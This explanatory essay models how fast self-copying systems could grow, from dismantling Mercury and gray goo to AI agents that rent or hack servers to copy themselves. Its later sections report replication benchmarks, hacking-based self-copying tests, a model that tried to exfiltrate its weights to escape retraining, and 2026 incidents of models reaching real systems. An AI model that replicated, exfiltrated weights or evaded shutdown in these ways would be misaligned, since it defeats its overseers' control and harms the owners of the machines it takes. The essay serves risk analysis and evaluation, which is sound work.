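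How quickly researchers can test their ideas matters as much as how many researchers there are. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) expect AI to speed up mathematics and computer science the most, because researchers there can make progress by reasoning or simulation, and to speed up fields with slow or expensive experiments less, such as particle physics and drug development. Robot manufacturing probably falls in between. An AI can simulate thousands of gear designs overnight, but testing whether a new gear lasts a year in a dusty factory may require running it there for a year.

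A hundred robots can test a hundred gear designs at once, which helps to find the best one sooner, but they can't finish a one-year test in four days. Engineers can shorten some tests by running parts faster or hotter than normal, but this works only if the parts fail the same way they would in ordinary use. If a new design needs six months of testing before a factory can safely adopt it, and the number of robots doubles every few weeks, the factory will build several more generations of robots before it can use the improvement.

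## Dismantling Mercury, and the limits set by energy and heat

Better production methods can save labour, material and time, but building a machine still takes energy, and nearly all of that energy ends up as heat. In *Eternity in six hours*, Armstrong and Sandberg (2013) modelled a factory whose growth depends almost entirely on its energy supply. They wanted to know whether humanity could send self-copying probes to every galaxy within reach. Their plan needs a swarm of solar collectors around the Sun, built with material from dismantling Mercury.

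They call their method exploratory engineering, which means working out designs that known physics allows but nobody can build yet.

### Taking a planet apart with its own solar collectors

The collectors send power to Mercury, where launchers use it to throw material into space. Automated factories turn the material into more collectors, which send back more power. Armstrong and Sandberg make these assumptions:

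- The seed is one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury.
- A third of the sunlight that hits a collector reaches Mercury as usable power.
- A tenth of that power lifts material, at about 9 megajoules per kilogram. The rest goes into processing or is lost.
- Half of the planet is suitable for collectors, which weigh 3.92 kilograms per square metre.
- It takes five years to turn material into a working collector in the right orbit.

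Sunlight at Mercury delivers about 9,000 watts per square metre. Each square metre of collector supplies 3,000 watts, of which 300 go to lifting material. In a year, that launches 1,055 kilograms, enough to make another 269 square metres of collector. The table uses these figures to follow the loop, assuming that the launchers lift only the usable half of the planet.

| Year | Working collectors, square kilometres | Power, terawatts | Usable material launched |
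|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.003 | None |
| 5 | 1 | 0.003 | Under 0.001% |
| 10 | 1,350 | 4 | Under 0.001% |
| 15 | 909,000 | 2,700 | Under 0.001% |
| 20 | 410 million | 1.2 million | Under 0.001% |
| 25 | 140 billion | 420 million | 0.09% |
| 30 | 39 trillion | 117 billion | 22% |

The launchers finish after about 31.5 years, close to the 31 years and 85 days that Armstrong and Sandberg calculate. If they also had to lift the useless half of Mercury, the job would take about 36 years. In both cases, they remove nearly all of the planet in the last four years. The final collectors start work five years after Mercury is gone.

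Armstrong and Sandberg write that the details matter little as long as the loop can sustain itself. This is true of the energy requirements, but much less true of the five-year lag.

| Assumptions | Doubling time once growth is steady | Time to dismantle Mercury |
|---|---|---|
| As in the paper | 7.6 months | 31.5 years |
| Ten times as much energy per collector | 11.5 months | 50 years |
| Lag of one year | 2 months | 8.6 years |
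| No lag | 23 hours | 52 days |

The second row matters because the model counts only the energy needed to build the collectors. It leaves out the energy needed to build the launchers, refineries and collector factories, although in the final year they would have to handle about two thirds of the usable material. If building them took nine times as much energy as building the collectors, the job would take 50 years instead of 31.5. This is still fast for dismantling a planet, but the model also assumes full closure and machines that need no human help, as in NASA's lunar design.

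### Mercury would melt first

*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature* points out that the power sent to the planet would heat it. A surface radiates heat at a rate proportional to the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins (degrees above absolute zero). If Mercury received the Sun's whole output as heat, its surface would have to reach about 97,000 K to radiate it away.

The loop above never uses that much power. Because of the lag, only about 0.4% of the collectors are working when the last material leaves. Even the power from that 0.4% would heat the surface to about 18,000 K. Iron and rock melt at around 2,000 K, and the most heat-resistant material known melts at about 4,000 K. Launching would therefore have to stop speeding up after 21 to 26 years, depending on the temperature the launchers could withstand.

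The next table shows how long Mercury would take to shed the heat from being completely dismantled, at a constant surface temperature. The middle column assumes, as the critique does, that half of the energy goes into lifting material. The last column uses Armstrong and Sandberg's assumption of one tenth.

| Surface temperature | Half of the energy lifts material | A tenth lifts material |
|---|---|---|
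| 4,000 K | 53 years | 480 years |
| 2,000 K | 850 years | 7,700 years |
| 1,000 K | 14,000 years | 120,000 years |

This error seriously undermines the 31-year figure, but not necessarily the larger plan, because the collectors could be much lighter. Armstrong and Sandberg assume 3.92 kilograms per square metre, equivalent to iron half a millimetre thick, but they expect a real collector to be a film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a frame of struts. The film alone would weigh 500 times less. A swarm of such films would use about 0.1% of Mercury, and at 2,000 K the planet could shed the heat in about 13 years. Miners could also use asteroids, which lose heat more easily because they are spread out.

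### Energy payback

A collector's energy payback time is how long it takes to produce the energy that went into making it. On Mercury, a square metre of collector takes about 353 megajoules and supplies 3,000 watts, so it pays back its energy in 1.4 days. For a self-replicating factory, the sum has to include everything in the copy:

payback time = energy to build the collectors and all other equipment ÷ power from the collectors.

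The growth rate, g, can't exceed one divided by this time, so the doubling time is at least 0.693 times the payback time.

Solar panels on Earth get much less sun, about 200 watts per square metre at a good site when averaged over day and night. Large installations of today's silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, according to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4*. Suppose a factory runs on panels that supply one megawatt on average. They produce 8,760 megawatt-hours a year, so making them took about that much energy. If making the other machines and buildings took half as much energy as the panels, an illustrative figure, the total is 13,140 megawatt-hours, which the panels take 1.5 years to generate. The growth rate is then at most 0.67 a year, and the factory needs at least 1.04 years to double. A half-year construction lag would raise this minimum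 to 1.35 years.

Binder's calculation from US industrial statistics gives a similar answer. Power is the tightest bottleneck in an electric economy that runs on solar panels, because the power industry needs 1.57 years to produce enough electricity to replace itself, which limits growth to 0.64 a year. Makers of machine tools need only about a month to produce the equivalent of their own equipment. With every industry included, the maximum growth rate is 0.48 a year, compared with 1.15 for an economy that keeps burning fossil fuels.

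### Solar panels made to last a year

Most of a modern solar panel's mass helps it survive 25 years outdoors, so Binder saves energy by designing a system to last only one year. The panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, which robots unroll and staple to the ground. With iron-air batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the system takes 10.4 days to generate the energy used to build it.

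The factories that make it also take energy to build. As with the robot factories, faster growth leaves less output over which to spread that cost, so Binder's payback time rises with the growth rate:

payback time in days = 10.4 + 154 × g,

where g is the growth rate per day. Setting g equal to one divided by the payback time gives 0.054 a day, a doubling time of 13 days. Construction and processing lags raise it to 16 days. Across his four designs, with up to 12 days of transport delay at every step, the minimum is between about ten days and a month.

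Several parts of the design are unproven. The panels use perovskite cells, which manufacturers have not yet produced at this scale. The batteries rely on a catalyst that has worked for hundreds of hours but would have to last a year. The truck fleet would have to recover the energy put into it 19 times as fast as trucking does today.

Even if all of it worked, the result would be a limit on the growth of the energy supply only. When Binder makes energy completely free in his model of today's industry, the maximum growth rate rises only from 1.15 to about 1.5 a year, because machine tools, steel and other equipment then limit growth. Robots and computer chips have longer supply chains than solar panels, and he thinks they could plausibly slow growth more. The two-week figure is therefore good evidence that energy need not prevent very fast growth, though it does little to show that an economy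 could achieve it.

### What living things show about speed

Living things already copy themselves at these speeds, so people often use them as evidence that machines could too. The table gives doubling times in good conditions.

| Organism | Doubling time |
|---|---|
| Fastest bacteria | 15 to 20 minutes |
| Fastest algae | A couple of hours |
| Duckweed, a tiny floating plant | 1.3 to 4.5 days |
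| Fruit flies | A few days |
| Rats | About six weeks |

These organisms differ in how much of the work of replication they do themselves. Flies and rats eat material that other organisms have already made, which also supplies their energy. A factory supplied with finished steel and charged batteries would also double quickly.

Duckweed is a fairer comparison, because it runs on sunlight and builds itself from carbon dioxide, water and dissolved salts. But it doesn't have to crush rock or smelt metal, and with no trunk and hardly any roots, nearly all of it collects light or nutrients. Its doubling time is close to the 1.7 days that Binder's panels and their local wiring would take to generate the energy needed to make them, not counting batteries or long power lines. So duckweed is decent evidence that a thin solar collector could copy itself in days if the rest of the factory took almost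 no energy to build.

We can infer much less from it about the rest of the factory. Duckweed makes only more duckweed, while an industrial economy has to make smelters, trucks, chips and the machines that make them. Binder notes that algae cannot generate electricity, hold up large structures or send energy over long distances. Davidson and Hadshar chose fruit flies for comparison because they have brains, but people cannot instruct flies to build industrial machines such as lathes.

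Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls the fruit-fly comparison a useful existence proof that physical things can double very fast, but weak evidence on its own. Evolution may have missed faster designs, so biology doesn't set a firm speed limit for machines. A detailed list of an economy's parts and the energy they require, like Binder's, is more useful for estimating its doubling time than a list of animals.

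### Six doublings to a warmer Earth, thirteen to all its sunlight

A machine economy could double only a few times on Earth, no matter how fast it grew. Energy Central's *AI, Fusion and the Limits of Growth* puts the world's current energy use at 20 terawatts, while Binder assumes 18. The difference changes the results below by less than a sixth of a doubling.

The Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight, or 1,361 watts for each square metre of a disc as wide as the planet. It reflects about 30% of this and absorbs the remaining 122,000 terawatts.

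| Limit | Power, terawatts | Doublings from 20 terawatts | Years if use doubles yearly | Years if use doubles every 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of absorbed sunlight | 1,220 | 5.9 | 6 | 180 |
| Binder's panels on all land | 6,000 | 8.2 | 8 | 250 |
| All absorbed sunlight | 122,000 | 12.6 | 13 | 380 |
| All arriving sunlight | 174,000 | 13.1 | 13 | 390 |

Adding heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight would warm the Earth by about 0.7°C if nothing else changed, and by perhaps 2°C with feedbacks such as melting ice and extra water vapour. After 13 doublings, the same simple calculation without feedbacks gives an average surface temperature of over 80°C. According to Energy Central, the surface would reach the boiling point of water after 400 years of tenfold growth per century, which is roughly right.

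These temperatures apply to energy that would not otherwise have reached the Earth's surface, such as nuclear power, fossil fuels or power beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, though dark panels absorb somewhat more. A solar economy would therefore run short of land before its heat became the main problem. Covering all land with panels is impractical, so the actual limit would come even sooner.

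More efficient machines would help, but not by much in heavy industry. The best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows, so perfect efficiency would allow only about one more doubling of output for the same energy. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) applies the same reasoning to other planets, and models how steadily growing energy use could make an Earth-like world uninhabitable for the species that lives there.

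### Very small machines that eat living matter

Heat also limits an older scenario, in which microscopic machines escape and turn every living thing into copies of themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler called this "gray goo" in 1986. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, calculated how quickly it could happen.

He starts with a single replicator of 70 million atoms and estimates that it needs at least about 100 seconds to copy itself, roughly a tenth of the time the fastest bacteria need. All life on Earth weighs about 5,000 trillion kilograms and is 23% carbon, the main ingredient of the replicators. If nothing got in the way and each part started working as soon as it was finished, the replicators would use up all this carbon in about two hours.

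Tiny machines drifting at ordinary wind speed would need about a month to spread around the world from one place. But releasing them at 10,000 evenly spaced sites could cut this to six hours, so Freitas doesn't count on distance for protection.

Heat is harder to avoid. Freitas estimates that the replicators would release about 100 megajoules for each kilogram they processed. They would need about 20 months to finish if global warming were to stay near 4°C, which he thought was close to the level climate scientists would notice immediately. A rough check supports this estimate. Spread evenly over 20 months, the total heat would equal about 8% of the sunlight Earth absorbs and would warm the planet by 5 or 6°C. Faster replicators would release heat at a higher rate and be detected sooner.

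*Re: Freitas on Gray Goo*, a message on an internet discussion list, quotes a faster case from the paper. If the Earth is allowed to warm to 27°C, about 12 degrees above its present average, heat begins to limit the replicators when they have converted only 0.001% of living matter. The last 17 doublings then take about seven months instead of 20 minutes. Under the heat limit, the replicators can process only a fixed amount each day, so their growth becomes linear, like that of a lunar colony that depends on fixed shipments.

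The writer of the message doubts the 20-month case, because people would notice the replicators long before they finished, but agrees that seven months is still a good deal of warning. However, at the 0.001% mark there would already be 50 million tonnes of replicators, and at Freitas's fastest rate they could reach that mass in under two hours if the wind did not hold them back. Defenders relying on temperature alone would start only after the replicators had spread over much of the world.

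McCluskey objected that the heat limit is not absolute, and that replicators with no need to hide could organise their work to spread faster than Freitas allows. This criticism of the timetable is fair, because 4°C is a threshold for detection and machines could survive much more. But the replicators would still have to shed their heat, which would be enough to warm the entire atmosphere by nearly 100°C if released all at once. Freitas's figures are therefore better evidence that the process could not stay hidden than that it would have to be slow.

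In their 2004 book, Freitas and Merkle repeat his conclusion that effective defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop and deploy. Drexler came to think that nobody needs replicators that can operate in the wild, because a desktop factory with fixed tools and conveyor belts would be simpler and more efficient. The lack of need makes an accident less likely, but someone could still build such replicators as a weapon.

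## AI agents that pay for copies of themselves

An AI model is a file, so copying it uses almost no material and very little energy. A running copy needs a computer, but companies rent those by the hour. An AI agent, a model with software that lets it carry out long tasks on its own, could therefore multiply without building a factory. It would earn or steal money, rent a server and start a second copy there, and both copies would repeat the process.

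These agents could spread only to machines that people have built. Their growth would depend on how much more a copy earns than it pays to rent its machine, and on how soon somebody shuts it down.

### Earnings, rent and removals

If the copies spend all their profits on new copies, their number grows each month at the rate

g = (earnings − running cost) ÷ set-up cost − removal rate.

Earnings and running cost are monthly figures for one copy. The set-up cost is the money needed to get a new copy working, such as a deposit and the rent due before its first income. Dividing a copy's monthly profit by the set-up cost gives the number of new copies it can pay for each month. The removal rate is the fraction of copies lost each month, for example because a provider closes their accounts.

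As an invented example, suppose each copy earns $1,200 a month, costs $1,000 a month to run, and costs $400 to set up. Its $200 monthly surplus can pay for half a new copy, so g is 0.5 per month before removals.

| Removal rate per month | Growth rate per month | Average life of a copy | New copies per lifetime | What happens to the number of copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | No limit | No limit | Doubles every 1.4 months |
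| 0.3 | 0.2 | 3.3 months | 1.7 | Doubles every 3.5 months |
| 0.45 | 0.05 | 2.2 months | 1.1 | Doubles every 14 months |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 months | 1.0 | Stays the same |
| 0.6 | −0.1 | 1.7 months | 0.8 | Halves every 7 months |

The population shrinks if the average copy pays for less than one new copy before someone removes it, much as the simulated robot colony stalled when its assemblers broke down too often. Defenders therefore don't have to find every copy. The population declines if they shut down more than about 39% of the copies each month, which corresponds to a removal rate of 0.5.

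The growth rate is very sensitive to prices because profit is the small difference between earnings and rent. With a removal rate of 0.3, growth stops if earnings fall by 7% or rent rises by 8%. If earnings rise by 10%, the doubling time drops from 3.5 months to 1.4.

A rent of $1,000 a month is realistic for a small model. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, a study by the lab Palisade Research, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran one on a single AI chip that rents for $1 to $2 an hour, or about $730 to $1,460 a month. A larger model needed two newer chips, which together rent for $5 to $8 an hour, so it would have to earn at least $3,650 a month before it could save anything.

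The formula also assumes that the copies pool their money. If each copy has to save the whole $400 itself, which takes two months, and loses its savings when somebody removes it, the growth rate falls from 0.2 to 0.047 and the doubling time rises from 3.5 months to 15. The highest removal rate the population can survive falls from 0.5 to 0.35. Pooling money would help the copies grow, but investigators could freeze the shared account.

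Chance can wipe out a small population even when the average line grows. If new copies and removals occur at random at the rates above, a population that starts with one copy has a 60% chance of dying out, and one that starts with ten has a 0.6% chance. Later, the greater danger is a weakness that every copy shares. At a growth rate of 0.2, the number of copies rises 11-fold in a year, so removing 91% of them once a year would cancel the growth.

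### When customers or servers run short

More copies also compete for the same work. Suppose each additional copy lowers every copy's monthly earnings by one cent. With a removal rate of 0.3, growth follows an S-shaped curve and stops at 8,000 copies, when each still earns $1,120 a month. Earnings have then fallen by about 7%, which most businesses would survive.

Scarce chips have a similar effect. If demand pushes up rents, the profit disappears just as quickly. If providers can spare only 100 servers a month, the agents can add at most 100 copies a month, while removals increase with the number of copies. Additions and removals balance at 333 copies. Each case in the table starts with ten copies.

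| Month | No shortage | Each copy lowers earnings by a cent | At most 100 new servers a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 12 | 110 | 109 | 110 |
| 24 | 1,215 | 1,056 | 324 |
| 36 | 13,394 | 5,011 | 333 |
| 48 | 147,648 | 7,589 | 333 |
| 60 | 1,627,548 | 7,961 | 333 |

The columns are still almost identical after a year, so forecasters would have to estimate the limit from the size of the market and the number of chips for rent.

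### The threat model of 2024

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, introduced the rogue replication threat model in 2024. Air and colleagues summarise the threat as autonomous agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown. These two abilities correspond to the two terms of the growth formula. An agent that acquires resources well but hides badly would make many copies and lose them all, while one that could hide but not earn would remain a single copy.

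Since then, the largest AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic at first treated the ability to replicate autonomously as a trigger for stronger safeguards. In 2024 it downgraded this ability to a checkpoint that would not by itself require them, and in 2026 it removed the ability from its thresholds. OpenAI moved replication from the capabilities it tracks to those it only researches, so it no longer has to put safeguards in place before releasing a model that can replicate. Over the same period, models became much better at the skills replication requires.

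Robert Wiblin, a podcast host, discusses a METR report on "rogue deployments", copies that an AI might start inside the company that made it. He traces the motive to training, in which developers reward models for attacking problems aggressively with whatever means they can find. A hidden copy on the company's own chips would pay no rent, so it would not need to earn money. But the company owns every machine involved and can switch them off once it notices the copy, which makes removal much easier than it would be across dozens of providers and countries.

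### Tests of the separate skills

The most systematic measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Its RepliBench tests, published in 2025, split replication into four abilities: getting money and computing power, getting hold of the model's own weights (the numbers that determine how it processes information), running them on a new machine, and staying there. The tests include 20 groups of tasks, such as passing the identity checks that financial services require and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

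Air and colleagues report that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups when it needed only one success in ten attempts at each task. This scoring is generous, because a model that succeeds in one attempt out of 15 has about a 50% chance of at least one success in ten. Outside a test, the model might lose the account it was using because of the nine failures.

The UK AI Security Institute later tracked how well models did on 11 of the 20 groups of tasks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and that by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on a new machine and keep their access to it.

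A model has to do all of these things in sequence without anyone noticing. If it had a 60% chance of succeeding at each of four stages, it would complete all four only 13% of the time. The UK AI Security Institute also made the tasks simpler than their real equivalents and judged that models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions. Even a perfect score on these tasks would not show that a model could replicate or that it would try to.

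Models do best at the stages of obtaining money and computing, which is some evidence that agents could pay for copies of themselves. But a model in these tests has to obtain money only once, while the growth formula depends on how much an agent earns each month beyond its rent. Experiments in which agents run simulated businesses come closer to measuring this surplus.

*SOCK* (Raizada and Chavarria, 2025) is a separate benchmark that grades models on whether they can start a working copy of themselves and whether the copying can persist across different computer systems. Raizada and Chavarria found significant obstacles, including trouble keeping track of earlier work and making decisions in groups. These results predate the strongest models of 2026, but an agent that loses track of its work would also have difficulty running a business.

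### Whether a model would try

The UK AI Security Institute had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously by the end of 2025, but models do try in some circumstances. *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025) placed agents in simulated production systems with access to a cluster of servers, and more than half of the models tried to replicate when the work put them under pressure. Models that were equally able to copy themselves differed widely in how often they did so uncontrollably. Models that reasoned in a structured way did so less often.

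In an earlier experiment that Air and colleagues cite, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents saying that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. The model then tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% without that training. Because researchers arranged these situations, the results are better evidence that the behaviour is possible than that it is common. How common it is matters less because a criminal could instruct an agent to replicate.

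### Copies on hacked servers

An agent that breaks into a server pays no rent, so the running and set-up costs in the formula are close to zero, and growth depends on how fast the agent can make copies and how often it succeeds. Air and colleagues tested this kind of copying in more than 1,000 runs, instructing each agent to break into a deliberately vulnerable computer on an isolated network and install a working model there. They counted a run as a success if the new copy answered requests.

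| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Success rate without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 43 | 6 | 6 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | 127 | 42 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
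| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

Only the Qwen models copied themselves. They are open-weight models, which anyone can download, so their weights were on the first machine. The Claude and GPT models run on their developers' servers and cannot access their own weights, so they installed a copy of Qwen instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can install another model.

Qwen3.5-122B was better at breaking into the target than at copying itself afterward. It took full control in 30 of the 47 runs in which it did not refuse, but only nine of these produced a working copy. An earlier open-weight model had already succeeded in 70% of runs at the simpler task of copying a model to a machine that researchers gave it direct access to.

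Air and colleagues also let copies make further copies. They gave one instruction to Qwen3.6-27B on a server in Canada, and it copied itself to prepared machines in the United States, Finland and India, one after another, in 2 hours and 41 minutes. In a separate series with Qwen3.5-122B, the success rate fell from 19% for the first copy to 9% for the second and 6% for the third, partly because the targets differed. At a 6% success rate, a copy would need about 17 attempts on average just to replace itself before anyone removed it, compared with fewer than two at 81%.

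Palisade built a public simulator that extends these results to an unlimited supply of targets. In the simulation, Opus produces 13,000 copies in twelve hours, according to The Decoder's *AI agents that hack computers and replicate themselves*. The number of copies therefore doubles about every 53 minutes. A hand calculation gives a similar total. Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes in the tests, so twelve hours allows 16 rounds of 45 minutes. If 81% of attempts succeed, the number of copies grows by a factor of 1.81 each round, and 1.81¹⁶ is about 13,300.

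This calculation assumes that every copy is as capable as Opus, but the copies in the experiment were Qwen models. At Qwen3.5-122B's success rate of 19%, the same 16 rounds would produce 16 copies, and at Qwen3.6-27B's 33% they would produce 96. The researchers call the figure of 13,000 an upper limit.

The unlimited supply of targets is just as unrealistic. The prompts specified which machine to attack, but a real agent would have to find reachable, vulnerable servers with powerful enough chips. Air and colleagues think this search would probably be the main bottleneck. Each of their test machines also had a single flaw, none of the usual defences, and login details stored where real systems rarely keep them.

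Jamieson O'Reilly, a security expert who was not involved, compared such test environments to "soft jelly" and said the outcome might look much less frightening in a company with even moderate monitoring. In Futurism's *Researchers Alarmed by AI That Can Self-Replicate Into Another Machine*, he also pointed out that sending 100 gigabytes through a company's network for every new copy would be conspicuous. According to the paper by Air and colleagues, however, moving large models is routine in places that do AI work, and companies typically take ten days to detect an intruder. O'Reilly's objection is strong for an ordinary office network but weaker for the servers a large model would need, because many of these belong to organisations that move such files all the time.

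An agent that pays for computers might attract less attention than one that breaks into them, so rented copies could last longer, but they would multiply far more slowly. With the invented figures, a copy takes two months to earn the cost of another, so installing it in 30 minutes rather than an hour hardly changes the growth rate.

### Cheap devices and small text files

Smaller models could run on many more machines. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, by Anthropic researchers Zhou and Freeman (2026), examines whether models could spread over internet-connected household devices, such as smart ovens and cheap Android TV boxes. A model with nine billion parameters, tiny by current standards, got an AI model running on eight of the nine kinds of hardware tested. Models of up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the separate steps but made mistakes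 when combining them.

GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model, completed the whole process in simplified tests. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* reports that the researchers had removed some security steps. Zhou and Freeman expect small models to reach the same level by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and think self-replicating ones may be possible soon afterwards. The forecast also depends on the simplified tests being a good guide to real devices. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with the open ones it warns about, which is a reason to want independent tests.

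Zhou and Freeman say the doubling time would be days, partly because the hardware is so slow. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* reports that the researchers got 15 TV boxes to run a fairly large model together. It also mentions Kimwolf, an existing network of more than 1.8 million hijacked Android devices. At 15 devices per copy, a network of that size could hold 120,000 copies. Reaching that number from one copy would take 17 doublings, or about seven weeks if each takes three days. Growth would then have to slow down, but no single provider could switch the copies off.

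Zhou and Freeman are unsure which form replication would take. One possibility they mention, quoted in Cybernews, is "a model that scams people for compute credits". Of their examples, this is the closest to an agent that pays for copies of itself, with fraud as its source of income. The arithmetic is the same whether the income is honest or not, although fraud would probably raise the removal rate because victims complain.

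Some agents could copy themselves without copying the model they use. *Personality self-replicators*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes agents such as OpenClaw, which consist of a few text files and a free program that sends requests to an outside model. Copying the files costs almost nothing. If the set-up cost in the invented example fell from $400 to $10, with the same profit of $200 a month, the number of copies would double about every day until customers ran short. But a model provider that recognised the agents could cut off many of them at once. The post compares the danger to computer viruses and says it is unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

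A model could also reproduce by training a new model. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, shows that small language models can do this and can evolve, with better versions replacing worse ones. This is still technically and economically infeasible for large models, so an agent with a large model would have to copy its existing weights. Digital copying can be exact, so the copies can avoid the gradual loss of quality that weakened each generation in the simulated robot colony. However, exact copies do not adapt, and a defence that works against one is likely to work against the rest.

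### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had accessed the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI software, during a security test. Anthropic then reviewed more than 141,000 of its own test runs and found that three of its models had also gained unauthorised access to real systems. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

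These incidents show that agents can break out of a test and into machines nobody assigned to them, and that developers may not notice at once. They are relevant to both the agents' ability to obtain computing and the removal rate. Sourbut (2026), in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity*, calls the Hugging Face case a swarm attack. But OpenAI was running the swarm in a test, so its size isn't evidence of how quickly agents could multiply if they had to pay for their own copies.

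Sourbut distinguishes full escape, which he considers hypothetical but perhaps near, from breaking into a system and breaking out of a test environment, both of which have happened. An agent would have to escape fully to keep paying for copies of itself, because one that has only broken out of a test environment still runs on its developer's chips and stops when the developer ends the test. To multiply, it would need a copy on a machine outside the developer's control, enough income to cover the rent, and enough time to set up more than one further copy before somebody removed it.

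Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) objects to calling the agents in the year's three major incidents "rogue", because the word treats software like a person and obscures other important issues. This is a fair criticism of claims about what the agents wanted. But the growth formula doesn't depend on motives, so copies that a criminal launched would multiply at the same rate as copies that escaped.

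After an incident, investigators could test directly for growth by counting the copies that agents had started on outside machines and how many further copies each of those had started before its removal. If the average was below one, the outbreak would die out without any new defence. If it was above one, the doubling time would matter more than the number of copies found so far.

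## AI agents running simulated factories and businesses

An AI agent that pays for its own copies has to keep earning more than it costs to run and invest the surplus in ways that earn more. Researchers have built games and simulated businesses that test parts of this ability. Some also give evidence on whether agents gather more resources than their tasks need.

### Production lines in Factorio

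In the computer game Factorio, the player starts with raw materials such as ore, coal and water and builds drills, furnaces, assembly machines and eventually a rocket. The factory makes the machines for its own expansion, so it has almost full closure and only needs somebody to decide where each new machine goes and put it there.

Hopkins, Bakler and Khan (2025), in *Factorio Learning Environment*, gave that job to language models. A model writes a short Python program that places machines or reports on the factory, reads the result or the error message, and writes another program. The researchers used two kinds of test:

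- In lab-play, the model gets all the machines it needs and has 128 calls to the game to build a working production line. For solid products, the target is 16 items a minute.
- In open-play, the model starts with nothing built, on a map with unlimited space and resources, and has 5,000 steps to build the largest factory it can. The score is the value of everything the factory has made, and complicated items are worth more.

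The 24 lab-play tasks range from mining iron ore with two machines to making a late-game product with nearly 100. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best of the six models, succeeded in 21.9% of its attempts and completed seven of the tasks, with production lines of ten or more machines. GPT-4o-Mini, the worst, succeeded in 5.2% of its attempts. In open-play, Claude's median score was 293,206, more than five times Llama-3.3-70B's 54,998.

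Most of the failures involved layout. Models put machines too close together to connect them, or broke a working line while trying to extend it. When a factory produced too little, they checked whether each machine was running and overlooked mistakes in how the machines fitted together. They also got stuck repeating the same action. GPT-4o made the same faulty call for 78 steps in a row, and Gemini 2.0 spent 100 steps making more than 300 wooden chests.

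### How fast the factories grew

Reinvestment in Factorio means using resources to build more machines and to research better ones. Each tier of research takes about twice as many resources as the last, so a factory has to keep doubling its output to unlock new tiers at a steady pace. Only Claude consistently put resources into research. It unlocked electric drills at about step 3,000, and its score then rose from about 200,000 to 300,000.

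The table compares that rise with what three simple patterns of growth would produce.

| Output per step | Total at step 5,000 divided by total at step 3,000 |
|---|---|
| Constant | 1.7 |
| Rising by the same amount each step | 2.8 |
| Doubling every 1,000 steps | 4.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from rounded figures | 1.5 |

Claude's factory averaged about 67 points per step before the new drills and 50 after. The research may still have helped, because output might otherwise have stalled, and steps vary in game time. But these figures show no sign of compounding growth.

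Even a much better player would find exponential growth difficult under these rules. One agent places every machine, so a factory with 1,000 drills expands no faster than one with ten unless the agent does more in each step. The simulated robot colonies had the same problem when only an original machine could build. A model could get around it by writing a function that lays out a whole mining line and calling it repeatedly, and the software lets models save such functions. All six models date from 2024, so their scores are poor evidence of what current models can do.

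Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* describes a more recent 141-hour test in Minecraft, another open-ended game, in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got further than any earlier AI system. The model put its most valuable items in one chest, lost them all in an explosion, and then did little except farm potatoes for several hours. A growing business also has accidents, and its long-run growth rate depends partly on how soon the agent running it starts to rebuild.

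### A vending machine and $500

Running a small business requires less spatial skill and more persistence than running a factory. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson, who founded the AI-agent testing company Andon Labs, gave models $500 and a simulated vending machine with 12 slots. The model emails suppliers, sets prices and tells a second agent when to stock the machine or collect the cash. The business pays a $2 daily fee and goes bankrupt if it can't pay for ten days in a row. The model's score is its cash plus the wholesale value of its unsold goods.

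Each model had five runs of up to 2,000 messages. One person also did the task for five hours.

| | Average final worth | Worst run | Average units sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 1,560 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 831 |
| Human, one run | $844 | $844 | 344 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 473 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 23 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 258 |

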